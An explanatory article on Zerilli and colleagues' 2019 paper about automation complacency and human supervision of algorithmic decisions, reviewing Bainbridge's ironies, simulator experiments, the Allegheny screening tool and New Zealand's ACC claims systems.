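# "Algorithmic Decision-Making and the Control Problem" (2019): Automation Complacency and Human Control of Algorithms

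## What do the authors mean by "the control problem"?

When an organisation automates part of a job, it usually keeps a person to watch the machine and step in if it fails. Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019), in *Algorithmic Decision-Making and the Control Problem*, argue that people supervise reliable machines badly, because someone watching a system that is nearly always right stops looking for its errors. They conclude that, except in special circumstances, algorithmic tools should not be used for high-stakes and safety-critical decisions unless the tools are significantly better than people at making them.

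"Algorithmic Decision-Making and the Control Problem" defines the control problem as the tendency of the human supervisor in a human-machine system to become "complacent, over-reliant or unduly diffident" towards the outputs of a reliable autonomous system. "Unduly diffident" here means too hesitant to question the machine. Writers on AI safety use the same phrase for a different problem, which is how people can keep AI systems more capable than themselves acting as intended. "The AI control problem" is a less ambiguous name for that problem.

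### A project on government algorithms

The paper appeared in the journal *Minds and Machines* in December 2019 and grew out of a project on AI and law at the University of Otago in New Zealand. John Zerilli, a philosopher of cognitive science with a background in law, had moved to Cambridge by the time it came out. His co-authors Alistair Knott (computer science), James Maclaurin (philosophy) and Colin Gavaghan (law) were still at Otago.

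In May 2019, while the paper was under review, the four of them and Joy Liddicoat published *Government Use of Artificial Intelligence in New Zealand* (Gavaghan, Knott and colleagues, 2019), a long policy report that contains a shorter version of the argument. The report covers the predictive models that public agencies were already using, some of them for two decades. Its authors feared that insisting on a human in the loop, many people's first response to such tools, could become a "regulatory placebo", a measure that reassures the public without protecting it. A human in the loop is a person who takes part in the automated decision or must approve it. Gavaghan explained the concern in the Otago Daily Times' *Report warns of AI use by govt*, saying that people come to trust automated systems too much, especially those that are usually right.

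Zerilli and colleagues worry that machine learning was bringing an old psychological weakness, familiar to engineers in aviation and heavy industry, into courts, police forces and welfare offices, where it was little known. They quote a 2018 French government report, which observed that a judge finds it far easier to follow an algorithm that labels a prisoner dangerous than to study the prisoner's record and decide on release. They also describe a case from the AI Now Institute, a research centre in New York, in which a risk assessment system in Washington D.C. ran for 14 years before anyone challenged it successfully in court. Their third example, from Virginia Eubanks's book *Automating Inequality*, is a child welfare tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, meant to help caseworkers decide which hotline calls deserved a follow-up. Eubanks found caseworkers tempted to adjust their own estimates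 of risk to match the model's.

According to Gavaghan and colleagues, Rhema Vaithianathan and others at a university in Auckland originally developed that last tool for use in New Zealand, but the minister for social development refused to allow a trial, saying that children were not "lab rats".

These cases are suggestive evidence at best. The French remark about judges is an observation, not a measurement. In the Washington case, an institution neglected to validate a tool, which is a different failure from a supervisor no longer checking the tool's outputs. Only the case of the Allegheny caseworkers comes close to the control problem as the authors define it. The cases explain why the authors thought the subject urgent, but their argument depends mainly on the older research.

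The authors returned to the subject in the "Control" chapter of *A Citizen's Guide to Artificial Intelligence* (2021), written with Liddicoat, John Danaher and Merel Noorman. Rao (2021), in *Friend or foe?*, noted that the book overlaps considerably with its authors' academic papers. Another reviewer, Reimer (2021), took the control problem to be the question of when and whether people should delegate effective control to AI systems. The 2019 paper uses the term more narrowly, for what happens to people after they have delegated control.

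### Bainbridge's ironies

The older research, called human factors, studies how people perform when they work with machines. It began with pilots and spread to ships, cars and industrial plants. It analyzes human-machine systems, in which a person and a machine depend on each other to produce one result. A judge with a risk score forms such a system, just as a pilot with an autopilot does, so Zerilli and colleagues can apply findings about pilots to judges. They also use "control" broadly, to include diagnosing and managing faults as they occur and planning for possible future faults, as well as steering or regulating a process.

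They trace the control problem to two papers from 1979 and 1980, but credit Bainbridge (1983), *Ironies of Automation*, with its classic statement. Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, wrote mainly about process plants in this five-page paper, with some examples from the flight deck. The main irony is that the more advanced an automatic control system becomes, the more crucial the human operator's contribution may be.

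She reached it by looking at how designers think. A designer who regards the operator as unreliable and inefficient will automate everything possible. The operator is left with an arbitrary collection of tasks that the designer could not work out how to automate. The operator has to watch the automatic system and take over, or call someone more experienced, when it goes wrong. But a takeover usually comes when something unusual is happening to the process, so the operator then needs to be more skilled and less burdened than average, and automation has made both less likely.

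Hollnagel and Dekker (2024), in *The ironies of 'human factors'*, describe an irony, in Bainbridge's sense, as a solution that increases a problem instead of reducing it. Bainbridge herself wrote, a little more cautiously, that automation "may expand rather than eliminate" the difficulties with the human operator. She was not arguing against automation, and much of her paper discusses displays, alarms and training that might help.

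### Four difficulties for the person watching

From the operator's leftover job of monitoring, Zerilli and colleagues derive four difficulties, and they want to keep them apart.

They call one of them the capacity problem, in which the machine works beyond the supervisor's powers of understanding. If a computer can decide faster than a person and weigh more factors more precisely, the person cannot check in real time that it is following its rules, and can at most judge whether its decisions look acceptable. But the computer was usually installed because human judgement was not good enough for the task, so the supervisor has no standard to judge by. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task". The only solution she saw was to make the computer decide by methods and at a speed that the operator can follow, even where this is technically less efficient. High-frequency trading leaves little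 room for this. In an example that Zerilli and colleagues take from *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30* (Baxter and colleagues, 2012), a trading system may execute many more trades while someone is diagnosing and repairing a fault in it, and some of those trades may exploit the fault.

Human controllers also struggle to stay attentive. Bainbridge drew on "vigilance" experiments, which showed that after about half an hour even a highly motivated person can no longer effectively monitor a display where hardly anything changes. Making operators keep a log was an old way to force them to pay attention to a steady process, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. The modern example is the driver of a partly automated car. When prompted to take over after sitting idle, the driver responds much more slowly than someone who had been driving all along, and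 must go from almost no work to a great deal of it in an instant. In Bainbridge's account, plant operators who controlled a process by hand would come into the control room a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing, but a driver in an emergency has no time to do this.

The attitudinal problem concerns trust, and it has two forms. Automation complacency is poorer monitoring of a system because the operator assumes that it is working. Automation bias is following a system's output while ignoring evidence against it, or failing to look for any. The slides from Zerilli's May 2019 talk, ILANZ's *Algorithmic decision-making and the control problem* (2019), describe both in these terms. For example, a complacent judge who is given a risk score never asks whether it is based on the right criminal record. A judge with automation bias may follow the score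 despite having a file with evidence against it.

It is debatable whether this is really a matter of attitude. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed the experiments the paper relies on most, and they explain both complacency and bias through attention. On their account, complacency appears when an operator also has manual tasks, which compete with the automated one for attention. Zerilli and colleagues reply that the manual tasks draw attention away only because the operator already believes the machine can work unsupervised. The effect does not occur when the machine is known to be unreliable. This seems a fair reply, though it makes the two accounts more complementary than opposed, since belief decides where attention goes. The difference still matters for remedies, because a lighter workload would solve the problem if competing work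 were the only cause, but a supervisor who trusts the machine may stop checking it even with nothing else to do.

The last of the four is the currency problem, or skill decay, in which people lose an ability through lack of practice. Bainbridge gives the example of an operator moving a process to a new level. An experienced operator gets it there smoothly with as few adjustments as possible, while an inexperienced one overshoots and the output swings back and forth around the target. Operators first lose their fine judgement of how much to adjust and when, so an expert who has only watched for some years may perform like a beginner. Their knowledge also fades, because people retrieve best what they use often and learn how a process behaves mainly by acting on it and seeing the result. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of her day depended on the skills of operators who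 had once run them by hand, which the next generation would never acquire.

The four difficulties make one another worse. For instance, a supervisor who cannot follow how a machine reaches its answers is more likely to overrate them. After setting out all four, Zerilli and colleagues focus mainly on attitude, as they say most human factors research has done since 1983. They mention skill decay again only in passing, as something that handing tasks back and forth between person and machine might ease. Summaries often present the paper as being about both complacency and skill decay, but it adds little on skill decay to what Bainbridge had already written.

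The paper concentrates on the attitudinal problem, which owes less to Bainbridge than the other difficulties do. Her section on "operator attitudes" is about boredom, status and the loss of skilled work. It opens with a plant where managers had to be present during the night shift because the operators would otherwise switch the process to manual, which does not suggest that they trusted the machine too much. She comes closest to discussing complacency in a single sentence, where she says that operators will not monitor automatic equipment effectively once it has worked acceptably for a long time. The authors rely on later experiments for their account of the attitudinal problem.

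### Six questions about control

Zerilli and colleagues place the control problem among six questions about human-machine systems. Their answers, in brief, are these:

1. What is meaningful human control? The system behaves as its operators wish, and they can correct it or stop it in time to avert the worst effects of a failure.
2. Is human control always necessary? They assume that effective human control is always desirable.
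3. Can the person safely be a monitor and nothing more? Not where the decision is high-stakes or safety-critical, unless the system is either poor enough to keep its monitor alert or better than a human.
4. If not, why not? Because of the control problem.
5. When does the problem arise? When a system is mostly but not wholly reliable.
6. Can anyone solve it? Not literally. The tendency to trust is an obstinate feature of people, and designers can only work around it, for which the authors offer three options.

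The second answer is the weakest of the six. The authors respond to the question of whether control is necessary by saying that it is desirable, and they argue for neither claim. The assumption is also hard to reconcile with some of their own advice. They would let a tool that outperforms humans run with nobody in the loop. When a person and a machine each handle part of a decision, the authors would bar the person from interfering with the machine's part and perhaps even from seeing its outputs. Someone who cannot see an output cannot correct it in time. Perhaps control then belongs to whoever installed the tool and can withdraw it, or perhaps very high reliability replaces control. The authors leave this open, and their definition of meaningful human control, which requires both good behaviour and the power to intervene, does not settle it.

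The fifth answer is the core of the paper. Zerilli and colleagues argue that improving a machine makes human supervision less important only when the machine is nearly perfect. They quote a study of drivers which found automation to be "most dangerous" when it works consistently and reliably nearly all the time. Supervisors stay suspicious of a bad machine, and although they become complacent with a nearly perfect one, this no longer matters because there are almost no errors to catch. The danger lies between the two, where errors are rare enough to make supervisors complacent but common enough to do harm.

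A more reliable tool can leave more errors uncorrected if its supervisor becomes less vigilant. Suppose a tool is wrong in 20 cases out of 100 and a wary supervisor catches 90% of the errors, so two get through. A better tool is wrong in only 4 cases out of 100, but the supervisor has come to trust it and catches just one of the four errors, so three get through. If the supervisor had caught two of the four, the same number would have got through as before, and a slightly more careful supervisor would have made the better tool the safer choice. A tool that is wrong once in 1,000 cases lets through fewer errors than either, even if the supervisor catches none. A more reliable tool leaves more errors uncorrected only when the share the supervisor misses grows by a larger factor than the tool's errors shrink. In the first comparison the errors fall to a fifth, so the supervisor has to miss more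 than five times as large a share as before. Whether people's vigilance drops that far is a question for experiments.

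## Do people really stop checking reliable machines?

Zerilli and colleagues rely mostly on evidence from flight simulations. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, ran two experiments with 40 people, who worked at a simulated cockpit on a personal computer for four half-hour sessions. In the main experiment, participants used a joystick to keep a drifting target centred, and switched pumps on and off to keep two fuel tanks at the right level. Meanwhile, an automatic system watched four gauges and reset any pointer that wandered off centre. Sometimes it missed one, and the participant then had ten seconds to notice and press a key.

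Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992), in *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*, give details of what appears to be the same experiment, which had 24 participants. Sixteen malfunctions occurred in every ten-minute block. The system caught 14 of them (87.5%) at high reliability and 9 (56.25%) at low reliability. Reliability stayed at one level for some participants and switched between the two every ten minutes for others. The review that Zerilli and colleagues cite puts the lower level at 52%, but Prinzel (2002), in *The Relationship of Self-Efficacy and Complacency in Pilot-Automation Interaction*, also gives 56.25%.

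Participants detected 82% of failures when the system's reliability alternated, but only 33% when it stayed constant. The two groups had been about equally good at monitoring the gauges by hand. In the second experiment, where monitoring the gauges was the only task, participants caught nearly every failure whether or not the reliability varied.

### Consistency or reliability?

Safety depends on the share of malfunctions that neither the machine nor the person corrects. This share equals the machine's failure rate multiplied by the share of its failures that the person misses.

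| Automatic system | Malfunctions the system misses | Share of those the person also misses | Malfunctions nobody corrects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant, 87.5% reliable | 12.5% | 67% | 8.4% |
| Alternating, 71.9% reliable on average | 28.1% | 18% | 5.1% |
| Constant, 56.25% reliable | 43.75% | 67% | 29.3% |

The alternating system failed more than twice as often as the constant 87.5% system, yet fewer malfunctions went uncorrected, as the argument about complacency predicts.

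However, the 33% detection rate combines people who had the good and poor constant systems. According to the 1992 report, people with the constant 56.25% system did not detect failures significantly better than people with the constant 87.5% system, so the level of reliability "somewhat surprisingly" made no difference within that range. If both groups missed about 67% of failures, more than three times as many malfunctions went uncorrected with the poor system as with the good one. The experiment therefore shows an effect of consistency, but not that low reliability keeps people alert. The groups were small, though, so a moderate difference could easily have gone undetected.

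The experimenters had predicted an effect of consistency. They drew on the psychologist Ellen Langer's argument that people who accept a first impression uncritically tend not to reconsider it when they meet the same thing again. A machine that behaves the same way every time gives them no reason to reconsider. Later accounts have blurred the distinction between consistency and high reliability. For example, Merritt, Ako-Brew and colleagues (2019), in *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, summarise the 1993 result as showing that complacency was greatest when reliability was high and constant.

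A fairly small gain in reliability can also make up for a large loss of vigilance. If people still catch a third of the failures, a constant system has to be only about 92.4% reliable to leave as few malfunctions uncorrected as the alternating system. At about 95%, it does so even if nobody is watching. These figures come from one artificial task and don't account for how bad each missed malfunction would be.

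*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* reports two other studies that address the level of reliability more directly. Bagheri and Jamieson (2004) found poorer monitoring when reliability was high, as Zerilli and colleagues would expect. May and colleagues (1993) also found that people detected more failures as reliability fell, but Merritt and colleagues report that even at low reliability, detection was worse than when people did the whole task by hand. Together, the studies support a gradual effect, in which people check less as a machine gets better. They give little support to the idea that a machine can be poor enough to keep its supervisor fully alert, which is one of the two exceptions Zerilli and colleagues make to their warning about people who only monitor.

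In all these simulations the machine failed far more often than most real equipment does. Molloy and Parasuraman (1996) had the system fail only once, and people who also had manual tasks were still worse at noticing the failure than people who did not. Thackray and Touchstone (1989) found a milder effect in an air traffic control simulation that Prinzel describes. Their participants had an aid that warned of possible collisions and failed twice in two hours. They reacted slowly to the first failure but faster to the second. They had no other task, so this fits the 1993 result for people who watched only the gauges. It also suggests that one visible failure can restore some vigilance, at least for a while.

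### Trust or a busy supervisor?

Participants in the 1993 experiment had a good reason to neglect the gauges. According to the 1992 report, the experimenters told them that the monitoring was automated and that they should concentrate on the joystick and the fuel, but also that the system was not completely reliable and needed supervision. When it failed, a green "OK" light stayed on. Someone who missed a wandering pointer may have trusted the machine too much, or may have followed the instruction to concentrate on the other tasks more closely than the instruction to supervise the system.

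Later work points to workload as a major factor. In *Detecting Automation Failures in a Simulated Supervisory Control Environment* (Foroughi, Sibley and colleagues, 2019), 96 people monitored several automated displays with reliabilities of 70%, 85% and 95%. They were worse at detecting failures when they had more to do. They also overlooked the automation's misses about two and a half times as often as its false alarms. This makes sense, since a false alarm draws attention to the thing that needs checking.

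The same holds outside the laboratory. Gawron (2019), in *Nothing Can Go Wrong*, describes an analysis of 143 incidents from NASA's aviation safety reporting system. The most common reason for failing to monitor was distraction by another task. Over-reliance on automation was a separate, less common reason.

Complacency may not be mainly a matter of thinking well of machines. In a study of 40 students that Gawron also summarises, those who scored high on a complacency questionnaire monitored an automated system less well. But they were also worse at a manual tracking task, and their questionnaire scores correlated closely with a measure of everyday lapses of attention, such as failing to notice road signs. The questionnaire may therefore have identified absent-minded students rather than trusting ones. Merritt and colleagues compared several questionnaires in an online survey of 475 people.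 Only their new questions about monitoring itself predicted how often respondents said they would check a machine in imagined situations, while general trust in machines did not. The survey did not test whether respondents would actually check.

Zerilli and colleagues reply that people let other work distract them because they already believe the machine is working well. None of this refutes that reply, but it is hard to separate the effect of the belief from that of the workload, since nearly all the experiments that found complacency gave people other things to do.

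*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concludes that complacency affects experts as well as beginners and that simple practice does not overcome it. Merritt and colleagues summarise an eye-tracking study by Metzger and Parasuraman, in which air traffic controllers who missed the automation's errors had looked less at the part of the screen where they could have seen them. Pilots gave a more mixed result in an experiment by Victor Riley, who let participants choose whether to hand a simple sorting task to an automatic system. Gawron reports that a third of the pilots kept using the system throughout a period when it was failing, while two thirds did not. In Riley's earlier version with students, only 35% used the system under normal conditions and 50% when they were busy, so if anything, many of them relied on it too little.

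*The Impact of Lower Degree Automation Reliability on Higher Degree Automation Failure* (2025) shows what can happen when people use one automatic aid to check another. Participants worked at simulated air traffic control with an advanced aid and a simpler one that highlighted aircraft that might come into conflict. The highlighting could help them notice when the advanced aid failed, but when the highlighting failed too, they were worse at detecting the advanced aid's failure, apparently because they had let the highlighting direct their attention.

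### The call workers in Allegheny County

Someone watching a gauge can see whether the pointer is off centre, but a judge or caseworker with a risk score cannot look up what will happen, such as whether a child will come to harm next year. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, point out that research on automation bias mostly concerns tasks with a knowable right answer, such as diagnosing a fault. Research on predictions about people has more often found "algorithm aversion", in which users ignore a tool after seeing it make mistakes, even when it is more accurate than they are. It is therefore unclear whether findings about pilots apply to judges and caseworkers.

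The Allegheny County tool allows a rare test with real decisions. Hotline workers there "screen in" a call when they send someone to investigate. Starting in August 2016, the tool gave them a score from 1 to 20, computed from county records. It labelled the highest-risk cases as mandatory, and workers then needed a supervisor's approval not to investigate. A technical fault, discovered later, had fed the tool wrong inputs, often zeros in place of real values, so workers saw some wrong scores. De-Arteaga and colleagues calculated the correct scores and compared them with the workers' decisions up to the end of 2017.

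The tool clearly influenced the workers. Before it arrived, they screened in 58% of the cases it would have labelled mandatory, and afterwards the figure was 71%. This agrees with Eubanks's account. But the workers did not follow the tool blindly. They screened in 66% of all the cases shown to them as mandatory, and 57% of those labelled mandatory by mistake.

The workers did better when the tool had underestimated the risk. Among cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they screened in almost 60% of those whose true score was higher, compared with about 30% of the others. Investigators later opened a case or provided services for more than half of the underestimated cases that workers had screened in, compared with 15% of the others, so the workers seem to have been right about many of them. Workers treated cases that should have carried the mandatory label about the same however low the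 displayed score was, even when it was more than 12 points too low.

This is the strongest evidence against assuming that findings from cockpits apply directly to public offices. It is also the opposite of what Foroughi and colleagues found, which was that people overlooked misses most. The nature of the work probably explains the difference. A hotline worker has to deal with every call, so a low score does not hide a case the way an alarm that fails to sound hides a problem. The workers also had the caller's own account and could open the county's records, which still held the correct information. De-Arteaga and colleagues add that the workers had learned to make these decisions before the tool existed, and they leave open whether people who start the job with the tool would do as well.

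The finding has limits. Most of the wrong scores were close to the right ones, and the researchers could not vary the arrangement to test which feature of it had helped. The gap between 66% and 57% is also modest. The workers were not necessarily wrong in the other 57%, because a family may need a visit for reasons that no score covers. And although the workers compensated for many wrong scores, they apparently did not discover the fault that caused them. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that they might have if the tool had displayed its inputs. Zerilli and colleagues count diagnosing faults as part of control, so by their standard the workers had only partial control.

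Studies of American courts also suggest that judges defer to algorithms less than the warnings imply. Kentucky required pretrial risk assessments from 2011, and judges released more defendants at first, but the increase almost disappeared within a few years. Judges were also more likely to accept a low score for a white defendant than for a black one. In *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2022) interpret this and similar results as a sign that people adopt algorithmic advice selectively, when it matches what they already believe.

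### An algorithm or an expert?

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc cite Zerilli and colleagues among those worried about automation bias in government, and they tested for this bias in three experiments in the Netherlands. Participants played school board members who had to let one of three new teachers go. For each teacher, they saw a short written evaluation from the personnel office and a score from 1 to 10 that supposedly predicted performance with 95% accuracy. Some participants read that an algorithm had produced the score, and others that human consultants had. The teacher with the lowest score never had the worst written evaluation, so participants had to decide which to believe.

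Few participants believed the score. In the first experiment, with 605 people, 11.5% dismissed the teacher with the lowest score when it came from the algorithm and 11.9% when it came from the consultants. In the second, with 904 people, the figures were 10.8% and 9.5%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In the third, 1,345 civil servants were significantly less likely to follow the algorithm than the consultants. This experiment took place in February 2021, weeks after the Dutch government had resigned over a scandal in which the tax authority used an algorithm that singled out families partly by nationality. Many of the civil servants mentioned the case. Among those who had not known that public bodies used algorithms, the difference was not significant.

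The second experiment did find a different bias. Participants of Dutch descent were more likely to dismiss the teacher with the lowest score when she had a Moroccan surname (12.3%) than when she had a Dutch one (8.6%), and the source of the score made no clear difference. The civil servants were instead less likely to dismiss the teacher with the Moroccan surname, which Alon-Barkat and Busuioc attribute to the scandal.

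This counts only partly against Zerilli and colleagues, whose argument requires that people trust machines too much, not that they trust them more than human experts. But if people treat both sources alike, much of the problem is about advice in general, and replacing a tool with a consultant would not remove it. The experiments also could not produce complacency, because participants made a single decision, with the contrary evidence beside the score in the same table, and had no chance to see the tool be right repeatedly beforehand. A caseworker who has to open another file to find the contrary evidence, late in the day and after months of sound scores, is much closer to the person at the gauges. No experiment described here tests that situation with a decision algorithm, although the Allegheny data come fairly close.

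### Losing the skill

Complacency can develop within half an hour, but skills take longer to fade, so laboratory sessions are a poor way to study skill loss. In another experiment in the 1992 report, Parasuraman and colleagues automated one of three tasks for ten minutes and then returned it to the participants. They showed no lasting loss of performance, which is unsurprising after such a short break.

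Medical researchers have begun to observe people over longer periods. Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that had introduced an AI system for spotting growths in the bowel. They compared 1,443 examinations by experienced doctors, all done without the system, from the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of patients before and in 22.4% after.

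The study did not randomly assign patients to the two periods, so a change in the patients or in the doctors' workload could explain part of the drop. Three months is also a short time for experienced doctors to lose a skill. They may instead have lost the habit of searching carefully, which would be closer to complacency than to the skill decay Bainbridge described. The distinction matters less to patients because, if the drop is real, doctors who have worked with the system find fewer growths on their own than they used to, and a hospital would rely on them to notice what the system misses.

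## What remedies do the authors propose, and do they hold up?

Zerilli and colleagues blame evolution for the tendency to trust a machine that nearly always works, and think organisations can only arrange the work so that it does less harm. For high-stakes decisions they see three ways to do this:

- (a) use a plainly imperfect tool, which nobody will trust too much;
- (b) split the decision and automate only some parts of it;
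- (c) wait for a system whose reliability is "near perfect (better-than-human)".

An organisation can combine these options. The authors sort the possible arrangements in a table, which comes to this:

| Arrangement | Authors' example | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| A plainly imperfect tool helps a person with a whole decision (a) | Medical diagnostic tools | Proceed with caution |
| A plainly imperfect tool helps a person with one part (a + b) | Tools that predict reoffending | Proceed with caution |
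| A mostly reliable system does the work and a person supervises | Partly automated cars | Danger |
| A better-than-human system handles one part and a person the rest (b + c) | New Zealand's accident claims system | Recommended |
| A better-than-human system makes the whole decision alone (c) | Driverless cars, eventually; software that predicts court rulings | Recommended |

It isn't always clear which category a tool belongs in. The authors list diagnostic tools as plainly imperfect here, but elsewhere they describe diagnostic software as approaching the better-than-human standard.

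### A tool poor enough to distrust

The authors argue that a poor tool may still be worth using because it may have information that a person lacks, or may work in ways that a person cannot. Their clearest examples are the tools that predict reoffending, which find patterns in very large databases. They compare such a tool to an expert witness, who helps a judge reach a decision that the judge still has to make.

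This works only if people distrust poor tools. In the 1993 gauge experiment, people did not supervise the poor system significantly better than the good one. Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg (2025), in *Transparent systems, opaque results*, describe a related effect, the "concrete life preserver", in which people facing a hard problem may cling to an aid even when they would judge better alone. They also report that people rely more on diagnostic aids as the aids improve, but by less than the improvement warrants. If people also reduce their reliance too little as aids get worse, they may be most likely to overuse poor tools.

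The tool's faults also have to be visible. A prisoner who stays in prison cannot disprove a prediction of reoffending, and a judge may never hear what happened to those who were released. Option (a) therefore suits machines with visible failures better than it suits the authors' own examples. The authors also warn that as tools gradually improve, the control problem may return before anyone notices, so they urge great caution.

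### Dividing the decision

The authors put most of their hope in a version of option (b) that they call dynamic/complementary allocation of function, or DCAF. Suppose a decision D consists of four smaller decisions, d0 to d3, and a machine is clearly better than people at d3. Under DCAF, the machine takes d3, and the person concentrates on d0, d1 and d2 and ignores d3. If the machine were plainly imperfect at d3, the person would have to work on d3 too, which is option (a). The more finely an organisation divides a decision, the more likely it is to find a machine good enough for one of the pieces.

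The authors deny that this works by keeping the person busy, and the experiments support them, since people with other tasks monitored automation worse than people without. Someone absorbed in d0 to d2 will probably monitor d3 poorly. DCAF is safe only if d3 needs no monitor, so its safety depends on option (c). DCAF's own contribution is to give engineers a smaller task to perfect.

The "dynamic" part of the idea is harder to defend. The authors want person and machine to hand work back and forth where both can do it, as a driver does with cruise control, partly because this keeps the person in practice. They add that this is safe only when the two are almost equally good, with the machine perhaps marginally better. But their general rule for high-stakes decisions requires the machine to be significantly better. Both conditions can hold only for tasks that people and machines already do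 almost perfectly, such as keeping a car at a steady speed. A court or welfare office would usually have to choose between a fixed split and handing work back and forth.

The authors also offer six principles for designing and assessing such systems:

- Division of labour: person and machine have clearly separate responsibilities.
- Complementarity: each does what it does better, and the person does not interfere with the machine's outputs.
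- Dynamism: they hand work over and back where this improves the result.
- Co-evolution: users can adapt the tool as their needs change.
- Pragmatism: the tool fits existing practices, even old-fashioned ones.
- Context-sensitivity: designers may weigh the other principles differently in each setting.

Only the first three have much to do with complacency. Co-evolution and pragmatism are sensible advice about introducing any technology. Context-sensitivity lets a designer set the others aside, so it is hard to say what would count as failing the test.

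### New Zealand's accident claims

The authors' model case comes from the Accident Compensation Corporation (ACC), which runs New Zealand's no-fault scheme for personal injuries. ACC receives about 2 million claims a year and accepts about 96% of them. Staff used to handle every claim at least partly by hand. In September 2018, ACC introduced an automated system, which the authors assessed from the agency's published plans.

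A claim goes through three checkpoints. The system first checks that the form is complete, and then looks for words that place the accident in a known category, such as "fall" or "rugby accident". At the third checkpoint, a statistical model built from 12 million past claims estimates the probability that ACC should approve the claim. If the probability is high enough, the system accepts the claim. If not, a second model scores the claim's complexity, and the system accepts the claim if it is simple enough. The system cannot decline a claim, and staff deal with any that fails a checkpoint.

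Zerilli and colleagues find that the system follows three of their principles: division of labour, complementarity and context-sensitivity. They consider it context-sensitive because it leaves out hand-overs, which would not help here. Their main example of dynamic/complementary allocation is therefore not dynamic. It also doesn't divide a decision the way their d0 to d3 example does, because the machine decides easy claims outright and leaves the hard ones to staff.

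Most of the safety seems to come from limiting the system to accepting claims. The authors praise the designers for turning a high-stakes decision into a low-stakes one, since a wrong acceptance costs ACC some money but doesn't harm the injured person. A system that could only decline claims and passed the rest to staff could satisfy the same three principles and would be far more dangerous.

ACC's figures also don't show that the system is better than the agency's staff. According to ACC (2025), the model estimates whether staff would have accepted a claim, based on similar past claims. The agency set the thresholds at a level similar to the results of manual approval, according to its *Claims approval privacy impact assessment*. Such a system can be faster and more consistent than staff, but matching their decisions is not evidence that it is more accurate.

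ACC's system has worked well for approving claims quickly. According to an internal review from October 2019, which ACC (2022) later released, the system automated 1.18 million claims in its first year, and the share of claims approved within an hour rose from under 20% to 65%. ACC at first had the system accept 70% of ordinary claims, then raised this to 90% in early 2019 because the remaining claims were putting staff under considerable pressure and the automatic decisions had been accurate. Staff checked about 650 automatic acceptances a week, and in 37,000 checks they found 7 claims that ACC should have declined.

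Seven errors in 37,000 is about one every eight weeks. The checkers were supervising a machine that was almost always right, and the authors expect people to stop looking in that situation. The true number of errors may be higher, but it would have to be many times higher to matter much.

The review also describes faults in the part of the system that records how each accident happened. The new codes differed enough from the old ones to distort ACC's estimates of the return on its injury prevention programmes. One model treated "bit" as a form of "bite", so it coded people hit by a "bit of" something as animal injuries. ACC revised 31 of its 229 coding models. The faults seem to have affected its statistics more than anyone's cover. ACC found them by monitoring the system's outputs. The authors' version of complementarity would in many cases keep the people doing the daily work from seeing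 those outputs, so somebody else would have to monitor them.

In January 2025 the model could still only accept a claim or hold it for staff. Holding a claim may also harm the claimant, since a claim waiting for a human decision can be declined because time runs out. According to ACC's figures, it declined 2,227 claims lodged in 2018 because "cover timeframes expired", and 9,136 lodged in 2025. The rise began before the system existed and may have nothing to do with it.

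ACC has since introduced a tool close to the imagined opposite. Bradley (2026), in *ACC's 'fully operational' AI tool is finding claimants for staff to consider*, describes HICO ("Highly Influenceable Claims Outcomes"), which the agency rolled out in June 2026. It uses Anthropic's language model Claude Sonnet 3.5 to read the records of people with minor injuries who have received weekly compensation for at least 50 days, and flags those whose payments staff might suspend. ACC says that people make every decision, but its internal documents list over-reliance by staff among the risks.

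During the trial, staff had to review a flagged claim within 72 hours. If they referred it to a clinical adviser, they were instructed to ask "why you think incapacity is not related to the covered injury", which assumes that the incapacity is unrelated. Advisers recommended suspension in 23.5% of cases with HICO, compared with about 15% when staff reviewed claims manually. The tool may have found better candidates for suspension, or the flag and the question may have influenced the advisers. ACC could find out by giving advisers a mixture of flagged and unflagged claims without telling them which were flagged.

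In *ACC defends AI assessment tool amid surge in claim suspensions* (Walton, 2026), an ACC executive said that half of the roughly 2,100 flagged claims led to no change, but he could not say how many of the others ended in suspension and how many in more support. At most about 1,050 people can have lost payments this way, so HICO explains little of the rise in suspension letters, from 17,310 in 2021 to 68,147 between January and October 2026. The share of unchanged claims also suggests that staff do not approve every flag. But HICO lacks the limit that made the 2018 system safe, and an uncaught error can cost an injured person their income.

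### Better than human or nearly perfect?

Options (b) and (c) both depend on the reliability threshold, which the authors define both as "better than human" and as "near perfect", as if these were the same. A system can outperform people and still make many errors. Software they cite predicted US Supreme Court rulings with 75% accuracy, against 60% for a group of legal experts, so it beat the experts but was still wrong one time in four. Yet in their table, the authors recommend letting case prediction software run with nobody in the loop.

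A little algebra shows the difference between the two standards. Let *m* be the share of cases the machine gets wrong, *h* the share a person working alone gets wrong, and *c* the share of the machine's errors that a supervisor catches. If the supervisor never changes a correct output to a wrong one, the supervised machine is wrong in *m*(1 − *c*) of cases. A completely complacent supervisor catches nothing, so *c* is zero and the error rate is *m*. If the machine is better than the person, *m* is smaller than *h*, and the organisation makes fewer errors than it did before it had the machine, even with a completely complacent supervisor. It still makes errors that an alert supervisor would have caught, and these become negligible only when *m* is close to zero, which requires a nearly perfect machine.

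The same formula suggests that the better-than-human rule can be too strict. If a supervisor catches a third of the errors, as people with the constant system did in the 1993 experiment, the pair makes fewer errors than the person alone whenever *m* is less than one and a half times *h*. Suppose a person gets 10 cases in 100 wrong and a machine gets 14 wrong. A rather complacent supervisor who catches a third of the machine's errors leaves about 9. This example overstates how much the supervisor helps, because a wrong risk score is harder to spot than a wandering pointer and, as the authors note, people who interfere with good systems often introduce errors. Still, the decision to use a tool should depend on how the pair performs. In *Automation Bias and Procedural Fairness*, a later guide for public bodies, Zerilli, Goñi and Masetti Placci (2024) come closer to this view. They say that a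 system might replace its users when it outperforms "a human or human–AI team on key metrics".

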